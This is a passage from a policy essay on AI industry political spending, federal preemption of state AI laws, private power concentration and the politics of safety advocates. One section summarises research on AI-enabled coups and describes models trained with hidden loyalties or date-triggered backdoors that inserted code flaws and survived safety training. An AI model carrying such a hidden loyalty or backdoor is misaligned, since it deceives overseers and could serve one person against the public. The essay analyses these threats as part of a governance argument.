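On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so the industry's money did not override public opposition where people could vote on the question directly. Campaign Legal Center presents this opposition as the kind of concern that the money does override, citing a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres near them.

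Anger at AI may not be the main reason for these results. Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Hallas, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*, 2026), and a swing that large has many causes. Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million trying to keep Congress Republican (The Fulcrum, *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans*, 2026). That is about six times what all the AI super PACs spent, and it failed too. Whatever caused the swing, money could not protect candidates from it.

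White's widely quoted total of $250 million covers two industries, and about $170 million of it was crypto money. On the morning after the election, White counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner. Crypto or AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million. But crypto groups had spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, where they failed to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The AI spending that White lists in the nine lost races adds up to only about $7 million, and almost $1 million of that came from Public First. The AI industry lost its most important contests, but it spent far less than $250 million on losing races.

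Fairshake still claimed success in about 92% of its races. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future follows the same strategy, so its win rate would be an equally poor guide to its power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

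Lobbying may work better than advertising. Kovacevich doubts that AI is a priority for voters, and a Blue Rose Research survey ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance. An industry is usually most likely to get its way on questions that few people follow, such as which state laws a clause in a federal bill would cancel. It can also spend on state-level races, where a small sum has more effect. More than $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into these races by August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

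### The Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two party arms were hiding where their money went. *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center's account, says that Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission, the Republican arm, had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

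The law requires a super PAC to name the firms that actually do its work. Campaign Legal Center argues that two companies with no public presence cannot have produced all those advertisements, so they must have passed the money on to other firms. It suggests that established firms may have wanted to hide that they were working for an unpopular cause, or for both parties at once.

If the allegation is true, Leading the Future broke the disclosure rules, but in a fairly minor way. The complaint is about who received the money, and the donors' names, which voters need far more, are public. The tactic is not unique to AI, since Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against an unrelated super PAC and a Texas congressional candidate. A quick ruling is unlikely because the commission already has a backlog of hundreds of investigations, according to NOTUS.

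### Four attempts to override the states

Leading the Future's central aim is federal preemption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. States have passed hundreds of these laws, partly because Congress has done so little. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate and argued that state rules would impede the market's growth. More than 260 state legislators objected, along with many state attorneys general. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The size of that defeat suggests that the industry had not bought Congress.

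In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump backed them, saying that China would "easily catch us" unless America had one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes. Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the response of Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right on the constitutional law, because a presidential order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The administration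 could reply that its task force only brings lawsuits, which judges decide.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC objected that the commission also lacks that power. By late November no court had ruled on either approach.

The pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's AI law anyway. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so Colorado might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

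Judged by conduct, the order is the worst of these attempts, because the president used lawsuits and the threat of lost funding to pursue a policy that the Senate had rejected almost unanimously five months earlier. The order still falls well short of sabotaging accountability, since states can defend their laws in open court and voters can see what the administration is doing.

The fourth attempt to block state AI laws offered federal safety rules in exchange. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, with two more House members from each party, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out its terms. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate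 how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The draft also required audits of the largest laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

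Safety groups disliked the bargain. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify taking power from the states. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn today's floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". A document from Trahan's office gives some support to both sides. It says safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. But it lists California's requirement that developers summarise their training data as preempted rather than federalized, which suggests that Californians would lose that protection.

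On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that keeps the audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place general law, protections for children and states' rules for their own purchases. In September Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

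### When one national rule is a democratic choice

Supporters of preemption have a respectable democratic argument. A company usually builds one model for the whole country, so a California law can shape what people in Ohio use, although they can't vote for California's legislature. Congress represents both states. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Federal law already overrides state law on many subjects, and this is not usually considered authoritarian. Asking for such a law and spending money on candidates who favour it are ordinary politics.

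The argument is much weaker for the ten-year ban, which would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with any federal rule. People who objected to an AI company's conduct could not have turned to state legislatures, which were the most willing to act. Voters could have reversed the ban, unlike the 50-year guarantee that Próspera claims, but only by winning over both houses of Congress and usually the president. By the test of effect, the ban would have removed a real check on private power, even if every vote for it had been free and fair.

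Rogelberg writes that federal delay suits Leading the Future, while state-by-state laws suit Anthropic and Public First. But states keep legislating while Congress waits, so delay helps the industry only if something else holds the states back. The December order was an attempt to restrain them, and Leading the Future's donors want a statute that would do so more securely.

The midterms have made such a statute less likely. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of party control, though a federal standard may join it. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and somebody would have to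 decide which state laws count as stronger. If it passed in that form, companies would have to obey both the federal rules and the strictest state laws, which is close to the opposite of what Andreessen and Horowitz spent money to achieve.

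## The argument that unregulated AI concentrates private power

In the 2026 midterms, voters could still reject candidates whom AI companies and investors had paid to promote. Some critics fear that this will not last, because AI could free powerful people from having to rely on anyone else. Their argument, which belongs to the test of effect, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI needs chips, electricity and money on a scale that few organisations can afford.
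2. A handful of companies own most of these resources.
3. AI takes over the work of employees, officials and soldiers, whose cooperation used to limit what rulers and owners could do.
4. No effective rules make the companies' owners answer to everyone else.
5. A few people therefore hold power that others can neither contest nor escape.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. The real chance would be somewhat higher because the premises support one another. For example, a company that needs fewer workers has more money for lobbying.

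### The evidence for each premise

The claim about scarce resources is true of the most advanced models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier draft of California's AI safety law, cites experts who estimated that a training run large enough to fall under the law would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI index. Universities, where much of the underlying research began, had largely stopped producing such models. But it costs much less to match the previous year's best model than to build a new one that leads the field.

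Ownership is concentrated too, though no company has a monopoly. Interconnects, a newsletter about open AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's own service. The four compete for customers, and in 2026 people from two of them funded opposing super PACs. A few people could gain unchecked power only if these companies acted together or one got far ahead of the rest.

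The premise about cooperation is the most important and the least tested. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days. Officers of an elite unit had declined to storm the Russian parliament, whereas machines that always obeyed would have done it. So far AI has mostly taken over office work, especially programming. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool. That is a large change for a software company, but police forces and armies still consist of people.

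The claim that AI is unregulated is inaccurate as of 2026. California and New York have passed AI safety laws, and competition, fraud and employment law apply to AI companies as they do to others. A fairer criticism is that these laws were not designed for the danger critics describe.

### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, the 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how AI could replace human cooperation. Like Buterin, they worry about rulers who no longer depend on people who could refuse, and they describe three ways this could happen.

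A leader could replace staff, officials and eventually soldiers with AI systems that obey him even when he breaks the law. Each replacement may look like an ordinary cost saving, so opponents may never see a clear moment to resist. Once AI systems do enough of the work, a mass resignation would no longer stop him.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally while secretly serving one person. Government departments and the armed forces could then adopt it because it passes their tests. If that model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them without further human involvement.

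The third route is exclusive access to new models, which an AI company's leaders can use before anyone outside knows what the models can do. They could set thousands of copies to work on hacking, strategy or weapons design. The copies could also do AI research, which would turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

Experimental evidence that hidden instructions can survive attempts to remove them supports part of the account of hidden loyalties. In a study published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, reacting to a date is much simpler than pursuing one person's interests for years without being caught. An executive who wanted to plant such a loyalty today would also need help from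 engineers, who could refuse or tell someone.

The coup scenarios assume that AI outperforms human experts at hacking, persuasion and planning, and that institutions trust it with important work. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives, so regulation does not automatically reduce the danger. A secret government project with one chain of command could give a president the exclusive access to powerful AI that they fear. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several parties to have access to the most powerful systems.

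California's law would cover little of this. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, covers the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that faithfully helped its developer's chief executive seize power would probably do none of these things. The law does almost nothing to keep a developer's owners accountable to the public. Its protection for whistleblowers may be more useful here, since a plot in an AI company would still need some employees to keep quiet.

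### "Artificial Power"

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, makes the left's version of the argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It argues that large AI models suit companies that already own data, cloud computing and routes to customers, because success depends on having more of all three, and that new companies therefore depend on the old ones. When a court was considering how to break Google's search monopoly, OpenAI and Perplexity both expressed interest in buying its Chrome browser. AI Now takes this as a sign that even successful AI start-ups lack their own way to reach the public.

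In the institute's examples, employers use AI to monitor staff, shops and landlords use it to set individual prices and rents, and immigration authorities use it in enforcement. The people it is used on often don't know that a system judged them and have no way to appeal. These practices already exist, and they fit Elizabeth Anderson's idea of private government better than a coup does.

Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming extraordinarily capable, whereas AI Now says its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well". They also disagree about who is responsible, since a coup requires someone who wants to seize power, but a company can leave workers and tenants without recourse merely by pursuing profit. Testing models for hidden loyalties, a safeguard against coups, wouldn't help a warehouse worker whose software sets an impossible pace. AI Now therefore favours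 labour organising, competition law, firm bans on the most harmful uses, and public investment in innovation that doesn't centre on AI.

AI Now also thinks concern about extinction has helped the industry. It complains that governments responded with voluntary schemes and testing standards that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped develop, while known harms got less attention. This criticism of the voluntary schemes seems fair, but it is less fair to safety advocates, who also campaigned for SB 1047, a binding California bill that much of the industry fought and the governor vetoed in 2024.

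Some of the claims in AI Now's *Artificial Power* have held up poorly. It said in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and none in prospect, that the industry was a bubble, and that AI systems often failed at basic tasks. AI systems have since become far more capable, and investors value the companies much more highly. These changes don't weaken the paper's argument about who owns the infrastructure. If anything, they strengthen it, because a technology that works gives its owners more power than one that is mostly hype.

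### Regulation as protection for large companies

Accelerationists often accept that concentrated power is dangerous but argue that regulation would concentrate it further. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that an agency should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI's future rivals would then have faced an obstacle that OpenAI had not.

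*Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. The comparison unintentionally helps the accelerationists, because the state created the private power that it later had to restrain. A royal charter gave the company a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and competitors could enter freely only after Parliament took the monopoly away in 1813 and 1833.

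There is also modern evidence from the European Union's data protection law, which was intended to restrain large technology companies but strengthened two of them, at least for a time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

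AI companies' behaviour fits this explanation only partly. AI Now notes that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman called regulation essential. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that pressure from the technology industry helped to weaken New York's RAISE Act. Companies that expected safety rules to shut out their competitors would have little reason to fight those rules. However, they may still welcome rules they can write themselves. AI Now criticises a 2025 California bill, SB 813, for letting companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence when injured people sue.

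### What a fixed cost does to small and large companies

An invented example shows why accelerationists worry about compliance costs. Suppose a law requires every AI company to write a safety plan, pay outside testers and report incidents, at a cost of $1 million a year regardless of the company's size. The last row of the table is based on thresholds like those in California and New York, and on an assumed cost of $100,000 for the middle firm's lighter duties.

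| Invented figures | Small firm | Middle firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $4 million | $300 million | $40 billion |
| Trains a model above the compute threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost if everyone has full duties | $1 million (25% of revenue) | $1 million (0.33%) | $1 million (0.0025%) |
| Cost with both thresholds | Nothing | $100,000 (0.03%) | $1 million (0.0025%) |

Without thresholds, the small firm pays 10,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. If it had been making a 10% profit, or $400,000 a year, it would instead lose $600,000 a year. It might close or sell itself to the large firm, whose finances the law would barely affect.

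SB 53 avoids this by applying only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All such developers must publish basic information about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report regularly on risks from models they use internally. In the example, the costs of a firm that grew past $500 million would rise by $900,000, or about 0.2% of revenue, which is too little to stop it growing.

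New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must also share the cost of the office that supervises them. If that office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay another $2 million, and small companies would pay nothing. Before negotiations changed the thresholds, the bill covered models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

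Start-ups that adapt another developer's model are also outside these laws. California's definition covers a developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself, so a ten-person company that downloads a huge model and adjusts it for hospitals has no duties under SB 53. A fixed threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

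Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York adopted the revenue test for large developers in place of one based on computing power. This weakens safety, because a company with almost no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and still have only the lighter duties. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product.

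Fixed penalties, like fixed costs, weigh less on large firms than on small ones. New York's amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). For the large firm in the example, $1 million is about thirteen minutes' revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for the same firm.

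The burden of broader laws is harder to estimate. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* warns of billions of dollars in costs across the economy, though it calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". The essay's LessWrong version cites an official study of California privacy rules that reach far more businesses than SB 53. The study estimated the first-year cost of one set of requirements at $21,874 to $32,810 per business, or about 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time. That cost is trivial for Google but significant for a company with five employees. The accelerationists' objection is therefore a good argument against rules that cover everybody, but not against SB 53 and RAISE, where it is weak.

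### Whether the state is more dangerous

Even a well-designed law gives power to officials, and libertarians regard the state as a greater threat than AI companies. The state can imprison people, tax them and send them to war, which no AI company can legally do, and most people cannot easily leave it. The export controls of June 2026, which took Anthropic's best models offline within hours, showed that the state still has much more power than an AI company.

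Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems that police, soldiers or officials use: number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch system for checking welfare applications, Israel's Lavender targeting system, a predictive policing platform in China, and Russia's Sfera facial recognition network. They found that the same kinds of feature help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected these features to vary greatly between the two. Governments used administrative data for policing and punishment, and operators ignored procedures meant to keep a human in control.

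This supports the warning that elected governments can misuse AI, but it can't show that states are worse than companies. Sania and colleagues deliberately chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or the control of information, which are mostly sold to governments. They also found that splitting a system among several bodies did not make it safe, because each could leave responsibility to the others. A private company, Flock Safety, supplies the American cameras, and police use them. Neither the company nor the state could exercise the resulting power alone, so it makes little sense to ask which of them holds it.

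In the coup scenarios, too, an executive who wanted lasting power would do better to take over a government than to compete with one, because governments already have armies and courts. A libertarian who fears the state therefore has a reason to care who controls the AI that the state uses. A safety advocate who wants the state to supervise AI companies needs to explain what would happen if the wrong person won the presidency.

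### Open weights and the size of the lead

Exclusive access is hard to maintain when another developer publishes the weights of a similar model, because anyone can then download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model now scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

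Other measures show a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, and models may have seen the questions in training, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work. The gap used to be much wider. In 2023, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a combined measure in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

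A lag of a few months is reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long. For now, Mozilla finds that open models are catching up, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months.

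These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, as Raschka acknowledges. That is a serious gap in the evidence, because the danger of exclusive access comes from models that only insiders can use. A company could be far ahead in private even when public scores show that customers have alternatives.

Downloading a model does not make its user independent of the companies that develop models and rent out computing power. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill more than a terabyte of memory. Most people would have to rent machines to run it, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Interconnects reports that many developers publish open models, but users concentrate heavily on a few. The leading developers can also stop publishing new models at any time, although they can't take back the ones already released.

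Company valuations suggest that investors don't expect free alternatives to compete away the profits. *Artificial Power* reported Anthropic's value as $61.5 billion in March 2025. The Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 28 times as much, after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. This is evidence of expected market power, though a share price is little evidence of whether a company can coerce anyone. Anthropic was only five years old, so the industry had not been closed to newcomers, but the company had grown with money and computing power from Amazon and Google, much as AI Now's account of dependence would predict.

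### The letters of summer 2026

In July 2026 the companies themselves began arguing publicly about concentration. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter that Microsoft organised, warned on 24 July that relying on closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers." 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. According to Willison, the letter seemed intended to head off government limits on open models after the action against Fable 5.

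That is very close to what left critics say, but some of the signatories are the companies those critics have in mind. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the machines to run them. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it suggests that they object more to concentration in models than in chips and cloud computing.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it replied that it had never advocated banning open-weight models. But it warned that authoritarian governments might build stronger AI than America's and that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some evidence supports the concern about cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the open model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had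 received the updates.

The letter and the reply also disagreed about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The letter defended it as a normal technique, while Anthropic wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic has a security argument, since distillation helps competitors in China, but it would also profit from a rule that made its models harder to imitate. Chinese companies publish the best open models, so a strict ban could slow the spread of AI well beyond China.

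On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Thiel would see this as the kind of worldwide control he warns about, though the letter asks only for the tools to be developed. The government did not restrict open models that summer. Mozilla reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it."

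### Rules that disperse power and rules that gather it

A rule is likely to disperse power if large companies bear most of the cost and officials have little discretion over who may compete. The disclosure duties in SB 53 and RAISE meet both conditions fairly well. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids large companies to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The filing mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company does not have to justify its model, as it might to get a licence. New York's regulator also has broad power to write further rules, which is a better reason for concern than the filing requirement. California gave its agencies no such power.

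Californian developers report to the state on the internal use of their models, but these reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. This protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from attackers. It also means that voters must trust a few officials to notice when a company's leaders have a model that nobody else has.

Other rules spread the resources themselves. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, which the California Legislature (2025) describes as a public cloud platform for AI research. The platform could help universities and small companies, but it is still only planned and does not yet provide them with any chips. Competition law can stop a cloud provider from favouring its own models, though a government could also use it selectively against companies it dislikes. Buying AI from several suppliers would make it harder for hidden loyalties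 in one company's models to spread through a government.

Licences that officials can refuse without published criteria concentrate power by giving the government control over companies and established companies a reason to stay close to the government. Uniform duties on every developer favour large companies. A ban on open weights would both favour large companies and expand state control, since it would remove the main alternative to closed models and require the state to police what people publish. Preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules protects the power that companies already have, though it gives officials no new control.

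An agreement to slow frontier AI development is harder to classify. If it limited only the most advanced models, competitors could catch up and no company could turn a short lead into a permanent one. But enforcing it would require giving someone authority to inspect large data centres in the United States, China and elsewhere, and that authority would also need limits.

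## Whether the accusers pass the same tests

People who call a policy authoritarian may be authoritarian themselves and still be right about the policy. Logicians call it the tu quoque ("you too") fallacy to answer a criticism merely by turning it on the critic. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The father may be a hypocrite, but cigarettes are still bad for the son. Even if every accelerationist wanted to live under Yarvin's Delegate, a world authority over AI could still become a tyranny.

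### When hypocrisy matters

Hypocrisy is relevant when a speaker asks for trust. Aikin argues that people defer to an authority only if they think he is sincere, and that someone who regularly ignores his own advice gives them reason to doubt his sincerity. Thiel needs this kind of trust because his claim that small rules lead to a world state is a forecast with little evidence, and his audience has to rely on his judgment as a defender of liberty. Accelerationists who cite the study of Europe's data protection law don't need the same trust, because anyone can check its figures.

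Aikin limits the charge of hypocrisy to cases where the circumstances are similar, the behaviour is habitual, and the words and actions are close together in time. Thiel wrote his essay on freedom and democracy 16 years before the Antichrist lectures, so he may have changed his mind. His praise of the CIA as a "rogue thing" is harder to excuse because it came in the lectures themselves. Sacks reversed himself over the June 2026 export controls, but one episode does not show habitual behaviour. The charge does not apply at all to the Cato Institute, which objected to the controls at once.

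A hypocrite's behaviour can support his argument. Critics of Al Gore point out that he flies around the world while warning about climate change. Aikin replies, in a move he calls "tu quoque judo", that if someone so motivated and wealthy can't avoid flying, society must depend heavily on fossil fuels. Libertarians could similarly argue that if even Sacks, a fierce opponent of AI regulation, defends arbitrary controls once his allies are in office, nobody should trust officials with such powers. Safety advocates who use the episode to embarrass accelerationists are also giving evidence for the accelerationists' main warning.

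After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a widely read warning about AI, opponents accused safety groups of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), a safety advocate, replied that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen's firm and Leading the Future. But the analysis covered accounts promoting the attack and included no matching count for the safety side, so it can't show that the accusation fits both sides equally. Johnston also concedes that many safety groups are well funded, which was part of the original complaint.

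### Shared origins

The two camps used to be much closer. Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005, according to a book that Gizmodo quotes, and a year later they and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, a conference for AI researchers and futurists. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, approached Thiel through the summit in 2010, and he became one of their first investors.

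The Bulwark describes Yarvin as a "prolific commenter" on the blog Overcoming Bias before he started his own. Yudkowsky was one of the main writers on Overcoming Bias, and his posts there became the basis of LessWrong, a forum that shaped much of the AI safety movement.

These links show that the same people enjoyed arguing about strange ideas, not that they agreed about politics. Scott Alexander, who wrote the most detailed attack on Yarvin's scheme, came from the same community. But safety advocates should judge both sets of links by the same standard. If Thiel's investment in Tlon proves he wanted Yarvin's form of government, his donations to Yudkowsky's institute prove he wanted Yudkowsky's politics, which is plainly false.

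### Safety advocates under the three tests

No leading safety advocate proposes a state without elections, but some have considered extreme powers. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what it might take to survive a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city. His example was making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. He did not recommend this for the present, and he warned that such surveillance could help a despot.

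Yudkowsky came closer to failing the test of doctrine. In 2022 he argued that whoever first built a powerful AI they could control would need to perform a "pivotal act" to stop others from building a dangerous one. To illustrate the scale of the act, he gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said this was not what he would actually do. A handful of programmers would then make an enormous decision for everyone without answering to anybody. He did not suggest they should go on to rule, and he now wants governments to stop the AI race by treaty.

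The treaty raises problems under the test of effect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without international monitoring. They also want to outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, which would be censorship even if it saved lives. Yudkowsky supports military strikes against countries, including nuclear powers, that build dangerous AI in defiance of the treaty. Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. This is a fair defence against the charge of recklessness, but not against the objection about accountability. Voters in a country that never signed the treaty could not elect a government to build AI without risking an attack.

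Most safety advocates ask for much less than that treaty. Some proposals fall between it and a disclosure law. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing advanced models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objected that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and could undo the social progress of the Enlightenment. How strong his objection is depends on how officials would decide who gets a licence, as the events of June 2026 showed.

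Money is the most serious problem under the test of conduct. Anthropic is a major donor to the political network that favours stronger rules, and the AI safety funders Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in the company. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, says Moskovitz's foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on making AI follow human intentions. Anthropic has also set up an employee-funded political action committee, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Leicht expects in *Failing the Future* that sympathetic employees of AI companies will start spending heavily once the companies go public, as Anthropic now has.

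These donations are legal and do not stop anyone from getting information or speaking out. But people who warn that AI will make a few companies too powerful are relying on one of those companies, Anthropic, and on fortunes that grow with its share price. This also gives them a reason to be gentler with Anthropic than with its competitors.

### What safety advocates reply

Safety advocates say they were worrying about concentrated power before e/acc existed. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance listed "robust totalitarianism" among the most extreme risks. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit to giving away part of any extraordinary profits, though this would not give the public any control over the companies. O'Keefe later helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, so at least one supporter of licensing had already thought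 about who would benefit from AI. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups continues this line of research. These works make it hard to argue that safety advocates care only about extinction.

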